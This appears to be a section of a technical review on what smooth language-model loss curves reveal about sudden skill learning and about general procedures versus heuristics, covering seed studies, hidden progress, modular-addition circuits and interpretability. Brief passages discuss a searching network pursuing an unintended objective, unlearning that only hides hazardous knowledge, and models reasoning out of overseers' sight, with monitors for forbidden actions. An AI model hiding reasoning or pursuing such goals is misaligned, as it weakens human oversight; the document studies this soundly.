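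Here a is the number of steps, the amount of data or the model size, and ℓ_post is the loss after learning. The fit gives the drop's size Δ, sharpness λ and midpoint τ, which they call the token's learning time. Apart from scaling, this function is the delayed exponential that Evans and colleagues fitted to human practice.

The average of the fitted curves closely matched the measured mean loss. The learning times followed an approximate power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later. When the researchers aligned the drops in each token's loss at their midpoints, the shapes looked similar. Replacing every drop with one common shape while keeping the measured learning times still recovered the slope of the mean loss curve for steps, data and model size.

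These results make it unlikely that every token follows the same power law as the mean, but they are weaker evidence that each token is learned in a jump. The fit gives a single midpoint and a low sharpness even to a token whose loss falls in three modest steps, so it cannot distinguish one gradual change from several small ones. Wang and colleagues say they use the S-curve to extract the main drop from noisy data and do not claim that learning is exactly logistic.

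The successful reconstruction also gives little evidence about the shape of a single drop, because any other narrow shape would have worked almost as well. Similarly, different single-skill curves lead to the same aggregate power law.

The widths of the drops could be more revealing. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the common curve shifts along the step axis without stretching, so a token learned at step 100,000 takes no more steps to learn than one learned at step 10,000. In the skill account, all single-skill curves have the same shape on a logarithmic axis, so the later token should take ten times as long. The drops looked similar across 40 groups of tokens sorted by learning time. If their widths in steps were also similar, the result fits the domino model better than the original quantization model, because in the domino model skills are learned one after another and each takes equally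 long.

Wang and colleagues also estimated learning times for a billion candidate tokens, then trained more heavily on texts with many tokens due to be learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss fell 11% faster, so learning times predict which texts will be useful at a given stage. In a second experiment, they instead fitted a power law to each text's loss and chose texts by the predicted improvement. The speed-up was about 12%. Since a gradual curve worked as well as an S-shaped one, the speed-up is not evidence for sudden learning.

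### Different seeds, different jumps

Most of these records come from a single network at each size, so an apparent jump might be due to chance in one training run. The random seed sets a network's initial weights and often the order of its training data. Among 160-million-parameter models that differ only in their seed, many apparent jumps in token loss depend on the seed.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, show tokens whose losses drop at similar times and in similar ways across three runs. The two findings are compatible, because they chose these tokens as representative examples and did not report what share of all tokens behave this way. A drop that recurs across seeds probably reflects something about the text, but a drop in a single run is poor evidence of a skill that models learn at a particular point in a fixed order.

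Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared many more seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of seeds for networks of different widths or depths. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, separating networks that had learned to add longer numbers from those that had not. As the networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful networks mostly rose gradually.

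A plot with one network per size can therefore show a jump even when the probability of success changes little between sizes. Suppose 40% of networks succeed at one size and 60% at the next. If a researcher trains one of each, there is a 36% chance that the smaller fails and the larger succeeds, which looks like a sudden new ability. There is also a 16% chance of the opposite, which looks like a loss of ability with scale.

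Critics of "emergent" abilities have argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, where an answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure. To test this, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, and still found the two clusters.

They found the same pattern in language models, using 80 restarts of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Each time, they replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

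| Model | Share of MMLU questions in training | Result across 80 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 5% | most near 0% accuracy |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 10% | two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion parameters | over 20% | all around 25% or above |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 10% | all around 25% or above |

In the second row, the loss also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). Guessing gives 25% accuracy, so the clusters mainly separate models that answer in the multiple-choice format from models that don't. The experiment shows that learning the format can be all-or-nothing, but it shows little about the models' knowledge of the subjects tested.

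These results mean that, in the skill account, the threshold for learning a skill may vary from run to run. As with Hutter's memorizing learner, the mean loss over runs can then fall smoothly even if each run learns the skill in one step.

It is less clear how much this matters for the mean pretraining loss. The addition test used longer numbers than the training data, and networks trained from different seeds usually differ much more on unfamiliar kinds of input than on familiar ones. Replacing the top layers of a finished model also keeps most of its training intact, so 80 restarts vary less than 80 independently trained models would.

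### Progress under a flat loss

A network may change gradually even when its error drops sharply with every seed. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied networks learning the parity of k bits hidden among n, the single-task version of Michaud and colleagues' multitask problem. For most designs, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell rapidly, which looked as if training had searched at random until it found the right bits.

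Several observations count against a random search:

- The time to learn grew roughly as a power of n, with a larger power for larger k. A blind search through the network's possible settings would take a time exponential in n.
- Random searches sometimes get lucky. About 7% of them would finish within a tenth of the median time, but in a million training runs none finished unusually early.
- Networks that started from the same weights learned at about the same time even when they saw different examples. The starting point largely fixed the moment of the drop, and later luck had little to do with it.

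Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that the gradient is slightly larger for the relevant bits than for the others from the start, so training steadily strengthens the connections to the relevant bits. One of their simplified networks shows why this progress barely shows up in the loss. Its output is the product of k linear functions of the input. If k = 3 and each of the three relevant weights has reached half its final strength, the output is only an eighth of its final strength. In an idealized version of this network, the error stays above 49% for almost all of training, even though the weights are changing throughout.

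The plateau also depends on the network's design. On the same task, two of the wider networks with polynomial activation functions had no plateau, and their error decreased steadily from the start. So a sharp drop in the loss doesn't show that the skill itself is indivisible.

Parity networks are simple enough to analyse by hand. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden progress in transformers learning ten standard algorithms, such as binary addition and graph search. They trained 18,544 models with different amounts of compute. On six of the ten tasks, the best loss for a given amount of compute barely improved over a wide range of compute, then fell steeply.

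They then examined the models with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a chosen quantity, such as the carry bit in addition, from a network's activations. In several tasks, the probes could recover intermediate results before the loss began to fall. Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features. The carry bit is a natural example, because a network that has computed it still gets the answer wrong until it also combines the carry with the two digits.

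A probe can also pick up information that the network holds but never uses. To check for this, the researchers removed each feature from the activations and compared the loss of accuracy with the effect of removing a random direction:

| Task | Feature removed | Extra loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | 41.2 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | 75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | next bit of the first number | 0 |
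| Addition, 32 bits | next bit of the first number | 92.7 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | carry | 20.3 |
| Graph search, 11 nodes | queue of nodes to visit | 43.6 |

The carry mattered in every addition task, but the bit of the first number was vital in one task and irrelevant in another. Being able to read a feature from a network therefore does not by itself show that the network uses it.

These experiments show that useful computation can exist before the loss reflects it, but a quiet feature could still form in a jump of its own. Barak and colleagues make a better case for gradual change because they analyze the gradient at every stage. Probes also detect only features that someone thought to look for. Naidu and colleagues took their features from textbook algorithms, so they would have missed the intermediate results of an unfamiliar method.

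### What each record can separate

| Record | Mechanisms it can separate | Mechanisms it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Token losses through one run | all tokens improving together, and tokens improving at different times | one gradual change, and several small jumps |
| Token losses split by direction in parameter space | one skill behind a token, and several | skills that arrive suddenly, and skills that grow |
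| Many seeds at each size | a fixed threshold for a skill, and a changing chance of learning it | sudden and gradual learning within a successful run |
| Probes and removal of features during training | a lucky discovery, and a drop prepared by earlier learning | methods whose intermediate steps nobody has thought to probe |

The records are most useful together. Suppose the loss on a token falls sharply at step 50,000. If the drop disappears with another seed, a fixed order of skills isn't needed to explain it. If it recurs, and thousands of related tokens drop at the same step, a shared skill becomes a good explanation. Probing the checkpoints before step 50,000 could then show whether that skill had been developing before the loss fell. Nobody has yet published all three measurements for the same tokens in a large language model.

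## What a smooth curve says about general procedures and collections of heuristics

Knowing when a network learned to predict a token doesn't reveal how it makes the prediction. The network might apply one method to many kinds of problem, or recognize a familiar pattern and give the response that usually goes with it. A smooth loss curve is compatible with either, and with most combinations of the two.

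A general procedure is a learned computation that applies the same steps to many kinds of input, including kinds rare or absent in training. The main example is internal search, in which a network represents several candidate actions or answers, estimates how good each would be, and outputs the best. A heuristic is a rule that links a recognizable pattern to a response and works only where the pattern is a reliable guide. A chess-playing network could search by comparing the positions that different moves lead to, or it could rely on heuristics such as taking any undefended piece. It could also combine the two, using heuristics to pick three moves and a short search to choose among them.

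Safety researchers care about the difference because it affects what a network does in situations its developers never tested. A network that searches must have some standard for ranking outcomes, and good performance in training doesn't guarantee that this standard is the one its developers wanted. If it isn't, the network could competently pursue a bad outcome in unfamiliar settings. A collection of heuristics is more likely to just make errors when the patterns it relies on stop holding. It isn't necessarily safer, though, because some of its rules may be harmful and a large enough collection may be very capable. Researchers disagree about how capable, mostly because they disagree about how well such a collection would handle inputs unlike its training data.

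### General and narrow circuits in one curve

The simplest mixture model splits the excess loss into a part that better general circuits would remove and a part that better narrow circuits would remove:

E(R) = G·R^−a + H·R^−b

G and H are constants, and the model assumes that the two parts add. If a = b, the model reduces to (G + H)·R^−a, and the curve depends on G and H only through their sum. A network in which weak general circuits cause 90% of the remaining errors then has the same curve as one in which they cause 10%. G and H are structurally unidentifiable in this case, so more training runs would not help separate them.

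Equal exponents are plausible. If every fifth skill on the skill account's ranked list is general and the rest are narrow, the frequencies of both kinds still fall as k^−(1+α), so both parts of the loss have the same exponent.

Unequal exponents help less than one might expect. Take exponents of 0.30 and 0.40, and let x be ln R measured from the point where the two parts are equal. In units of either part's size at that point, the sum is

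e^−0.30x + e^−0.40x = 2·e^−0.35x·cosh(0.05x)

The factor 2·e^−0.35x is a single power law with exponent 0.35, and the hyperbolic cosine measures the departure from it. Over four decades centred on the crossing point, the departure never exceeds 2.7%:

| R relative to the crossing point | Share of the excess in the slower part | Sum divided by the single power law | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
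| 1/100 | 39% | 1.027 | 0.361 |
| 1/10 | 44% | 1.007 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 56% | 1.007 | 0.344 |
| 100 | 61% | 1.027 | 0.339 |

A careful experimenter could measure a 2.7% bend if the floor were known exactly, but adjusting the floor and exponent together can account for most of it. A single power law with an exponent of 0.359, on a floor raised by 1.6% of the excess at the crossing point, matches the sum to within 0.7%. If that excess is 0.35 nats, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit for a billion parameters and unlimited data, the floor has to move by less than 0.006 nats, which is well within its standard error of 0.03 in the Chinchilla refit.

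Exponents further apart would be easier to detect. With 0.20 and 0.50, the departure reaches 25% at the ends of the same range. But even a perfect fit would give only two exponents and two constants, which aren't enough to tell which part belongs to the general circuits.

The model also describes only the errors a network still makes, not how it gets things right. A general circuit that the network has fully learned contributes nothing to the excess loss. If a network fully learned search early and spent the rest of training learning names and dates, its remaining excess loss would come entirely from narrow facts it had not yet learned, even if it used search all the time.

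### Skills the network never learns

A power law in the loss doesn't show that the network can learn everything the text requires. Suppose every M-th skill on the quantization model's list is impossible for a network to learn, perhaps because its architecture cannot carry out those skills. Michaud found that the exponent stays the same and only the loss floor rises.

The share of predictions that need a missing skill is

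Σ_j p_{jM} = M^−(1+α)·[Σ_j j^−(1+α)]/ζ(1+α) = M^−(1+α)

because the sum in brackets is the zeta function itself. For M = 10 and α = 0.34 this is 10^−1.34, or about 5% of the reducible loss, meaning the loss that a network with every skill would avoid. The other skills make up nine-tenths of any long stretch of the list, so their contribution beyond rank n still falls as n^−α.

A 5% rise in loss from missing skills is hard to distinguish from the entropy of the text. Suppose that a network without any skills guesses evenly among 32,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.4 nats, and that the true entropy is 1.41 nats. The missing skills would then add about 0.41 nats, and a perfect fit would put the floor at 1.82, the same value as in the Chinchilla refit. A theorist would naturally read 1.82 as the entropy of the text. Showing otherwise would require an independent estimate of the entropy, or a different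 kind of predictor that beats the fitted floor on the same text.

The result depends on the missing skills being spread evenly through the list. If they were all rare, the curve would steepen as the network ran out of skills it could learn. But we would expect an even spread if the network lacked some ability, such as search, that both common and rare skills sometimes require.

### A sudden procedure under a smooth curve

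A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out the sudden appearance of a general procedure. Suppose a network acquires internal search between two checkpoints, and this lowers the loss by 1 nat on one token in 10,000. The mean loss falls by 0.0001 nats. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, adding less than 0.1% more parameters to a billion-parameter network would lower the loss by the same amount. If the change on single tokens had a standard deviation of 1 nat, the sampling error of the mean change would be about 0.0001 nats even with 100 million test tokens. Differences between random seeds would add to that error.

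A general procedure can help on many kinds of input and still have little effect on the mean loss, because those inputs may account for few tokens. Search, for example, might help with chess moves, travel routes, proofs and crossword clues, which together make up very little of ordinary web text. Even within those passages, heuristics may already predict most tokens well, so search may improve only the few that require looking ahead.

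A bound on the size of an unseen jump would rescue part of the argument. If the measurements exclude any sudden drop in the mean larger than ε, then a procedure that suddenly saved J nats on a share f of tokens must satisfy

f·J < ε

With ε = 0.001 nats, no procedure can have suddenly reduced the loss by 1 nat on more than one token in a thousand, or by 0.1 nats on more than one in a hundred. This would exclude a sudden change in how the network predicts most text, but not the sudden appearance of a planner that matters only in rare passages. The bound also requires closely spaced checkpoints, because the ordinary decline between distant ones could hide a jump.

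A targeted test can lower the bound greatly. If one token in ten in the test set depends on search, the same procedure would lower the mean loss by 0.1 nats, and 10,000 tokens would measure that change with a standard error of about 0.01. Choosing the test set is the hard part, because the experimenter has to guess in advance where the procedure would help.

### What a skill can contain

A good fit to the quantization model doesn't show that a network is a "bag of heuristics", with one small rule for each skill. The model describes a skill only by how often predictions need it and how much it reduces the loss, so the equations are the same whatever the network does internally when it uses the skill. Michaud and colleagues' own examples of skills include procedures as well as facts, and a skill could just as well be a search algorithm.

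How often a skill is needed also doesn't show whether it is general or narrow. With α = 0.34, the most common skill is needed for about 28% of predictions, the hundredth most common for about 0.06%, and the twelve-thousandth for about one in a million. A common skill can be narrow, such as a rule for when to end a sentence. A method for solving equations is rarely needed in ordinary text, even though it applies to endlessly many equations.

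To support the bag-of-heuristics conclusion, researchers would have to measure how widely each skill applies. They could disable the components that a network uses for one skill and record which predictions get worse. The conclusion would be well founded if, for nearly all the skills in a representative sample, predictions got worse only on one narrow kind of text. Researchers could also leave one kind of planning problem out of the training data and test whether training on other kinds improves performance on it. A general planning procedure should transfer, though a failure to transfer might only mean that the network has such a procedure but doesn't detect that the new problem requires planning.

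### How far a lookup table can go

A learner that never generalizes can keep improving with more data as long as it has rare items left to store. Hutter's lookup-table learner is an example. With Zipfian frequencies and α = 0.34, its error falls with an exponent of 0.25, close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published. This counters the argument, sometimes made, that continued improvement is a sign of generality because memorization must eventually stop helping.

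We can still support a weaker claim by counting the possible inputs. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, so a network could store all their sums. For numbers of up to ten digits there are 10^20 pairs, far more than any training set contains. A network that correctly adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers therefore cannot be reading complete answers from a table.

Even so, this doesn't distinguish a general procedure from a collection of simple rules. A table with 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a possible carry, can add numbers of any length if the network applies it column by column, as children learn to do at school. Each step is a lookup, and the procedure is general because it reuses the same table in every column. Testing the network on longer numbers than any in training would check for this reuse more directly than extending the loss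 curve by another factor of ten.

### Clock and Pizza

Small networks offer direct evidence that models can perform equally well while computing their answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition, in this case adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so three hours after ten is one. Many of the networks arranged the 59 numbers around circles in their internal representations and got every test sum right, but they appeared to use two different methods.

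In the Clock method, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplying their coordinates. Its score for a possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle. The score is highest when c is the correct sum.

In the Pizza method, the network averages the two input vectors, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by determining which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The score becomes

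|cos(w(a − b)/2)|·cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the average vector. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums are 8 and 10, and the method fails on such pairs. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor still drops below 0.03 for the pairs closest to being opposite.

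Zhong and colleagues compared a network whose attention was fixed and uniform with one whose attention was learned:

| Measurement | Fixed attention (Pizza) | Learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the score's gradients for the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Share of variation in the correct answer's score not explained by a − b | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy using only three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

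The Pizza network was only 32.8% accurate with a single circle. It reached full accuracy by combining several circles, each an unreliable rule that failed on different pairs.

The method a network learned depended on its design. As learned attention gradually replaced fixed attention, networks switched fairly abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher proportion of learned attention. The training data stayed the same, so a theory that predicted the computation from the data alone would miss the switch.

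Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular representations, and so did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The researchers found networks that arranged numbers along lines and three-dimensional curves, but left the methods those networks used for later study.

Accuracy doesn't distinguish Clock from Pizza, and mean loss may not either, because a network can scale all its scores up or down together. Losses on individual sums are more informative because the two methods are imperfect in different ways. In a Pizza network, the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the inputs, so grouping the losses by a − b could reveal the method without anyone inspecting the network's internals.

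### One algorithm or two?

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later disputed whether Clock and Pizza are different. It examined groups of neurons that respond to the same circle, including groups in one Clock and one Pizza network from the original study. In both networks, two coordinates captured more than 99% of the variation in the signals reaching the first layer of neurons after attention. Those coordinates formed the same filled disc, which is what averaging the inputs produces. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

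This weakens the best-known example of different algorithms performing equally well, though it doesn't explain the large measured differences in gradients and scores. The general point still stands, because the same researchers found that a network solves the same task with a different internal geometry when it receives the two input vectors side by side instead of added together. That network needs four coordinates, and its signals form the surface of a doughnut.

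The dispute is partly about what counts as one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares the algorithm that networks learn for modular addition to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of linked points, which programmers can implement with different data structures. In this account, each neuron responds to a band of possible answers that are close together once the numbers are put in a suitable order. One neuron narrows the answer only crudely, but neurons based on a few different frequencies, or spacings of the numbers around a circle, together leave only one possible answer.

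They prove a formula for how many random frequencies are enough to keep the correct score ahead of every other by a tenth of its maximum. For a 90% chance of success, the formula gives five frequencies for a modulus of 59 and nine for a modulus of 5,900. A single neuron here looks like a heuristic, while the whole set looks like a general procedure for addition. So part of the disagreement about search and heuristics may be about which level of description to use, and no measurement of the loss can settle that.

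Researchers can also misread a circuit. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team attributed a supposedly universal method to networks that combine permutations, and that another team studied networks trained under identical conditions and found a different method. Looking inside a network gives better evidence than the loss curve does, but researchers still have to interpret it.

### Small transformers that may be looking up sums

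The training data can also change how a network appears to do arithmetic. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) describes small transformers trained on nested expressions built from four operations: maximum, minimum, median and sum modulo 26. Networks trained only on sums needed at least twice as many parameters to succeed as those that also learned other operations.

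Among the successful networks, those trained on a mixture had vectors for the numbers in numerical order, with odd and even numbers clearly separated. The vectors in those trained only on sums had no visible structure, and Both and colleagues suggest that these networks memorize an addition table. In a version with numbers up to 9, replacing the sums with a scrambled table made the task about as hard as ordinary sums alone, as one would expect if the networks treated the numbers as arbitrary symbols.

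The hypothesis is plausible but unproven. A table for adding two of the 26 numbers needs only 676 entries, and a network that applied it twice could add three numbers in a combination it had never seen. The test set held out combinations of three numbers, so high accuracy on it cannot rule out lookup. The evidence from the vectors has a weakness, because the main comparison averages over many networks. If each network arranged the numbers around a circle with a different spacing, as in modular addition, the average would look unstructured even if each network's pattern were clear. Plots of the sum-only vectors during training also lack clear structure, which makes it less likely that averaging hid a pattern but doesn't rule it out.

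A transfer experiment supports the idea that the networks can reach different solutions. Both et al. took a network that was too small to learn sums from scratch, trained it on maximum and median, and then gradually switched it to sums. It began learning sums at once and kept its ordered number vectors. The minimum size needed to learn sums therefore depended on the network's earlier training, which a curve of loss against size for one training scheme would not show.

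### How far inspection reaches in late 2026

Researchers can now describe the parts of large language models much better than they could a few years ago. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable, even by the most generous measure. The new figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job.

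Identifying the procedure a network carries out requires knowing how its neurons work together, as well as what each one does. One neuron might detect that a chess piece is under attack, and that signal could feed either a simple rule or a search over possible replies. Finding that most neurons have a single job therefore does not favour heuristics, because a search algorithm also consists of parts with simple jobs.

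Judging an explanation by its effect on average loss can also hide mechanisms that matter on only a few tokens. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a forum post (testingthewaters, 2026), describes a Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token. If the loss were 2 nats, the increase would be 0.058 nats, which is 580 times the average effect of a procedure that saves 1 nat on one token in 10,000. The discarded activations could therefore include a rarely used planning circuit. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these findings apply to those laboratories' unpublished architectures.

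Researchers have already distinguished mechanisms behind similar test scores by inspecting models' internals. "Unlearning" methods are supposed to delete hazardous knowledge from a model, and developers check them by confirming that the model does badly on questions about that knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to study models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Low scores alone would not have been enough to tell the difference, which matters because someone might recover hidden knowledge.

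To detect internal search, researchers would need to find that the network represents several candidate actions, with an estimate of how good each is, before it chooses one. They would then have to change one of those estimates and check that the choice changes with it. Finding the same components at work in chess, route planning and proofs would show that the procedure is general. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a preliminary result on an improved method for translating a network's intermediate activity into words, which more reliably reveals the intermediate concepts a model uses in its reasoning. Such a method might reveal the candidates, but researchers would still have to intervene on the network to establish that it compares them.

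Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had shifted over the past year from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how they interact. It now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

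When a model writes out its options and compares them, anyone can read the search in its text. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of whatever procedure it uses is now visible only through internal measurements. Anthropic is developing monitors that may detect a model considering a forbidden action, but they can do so without establishing whether the model arrived at that action through search or a collection of heuristics.
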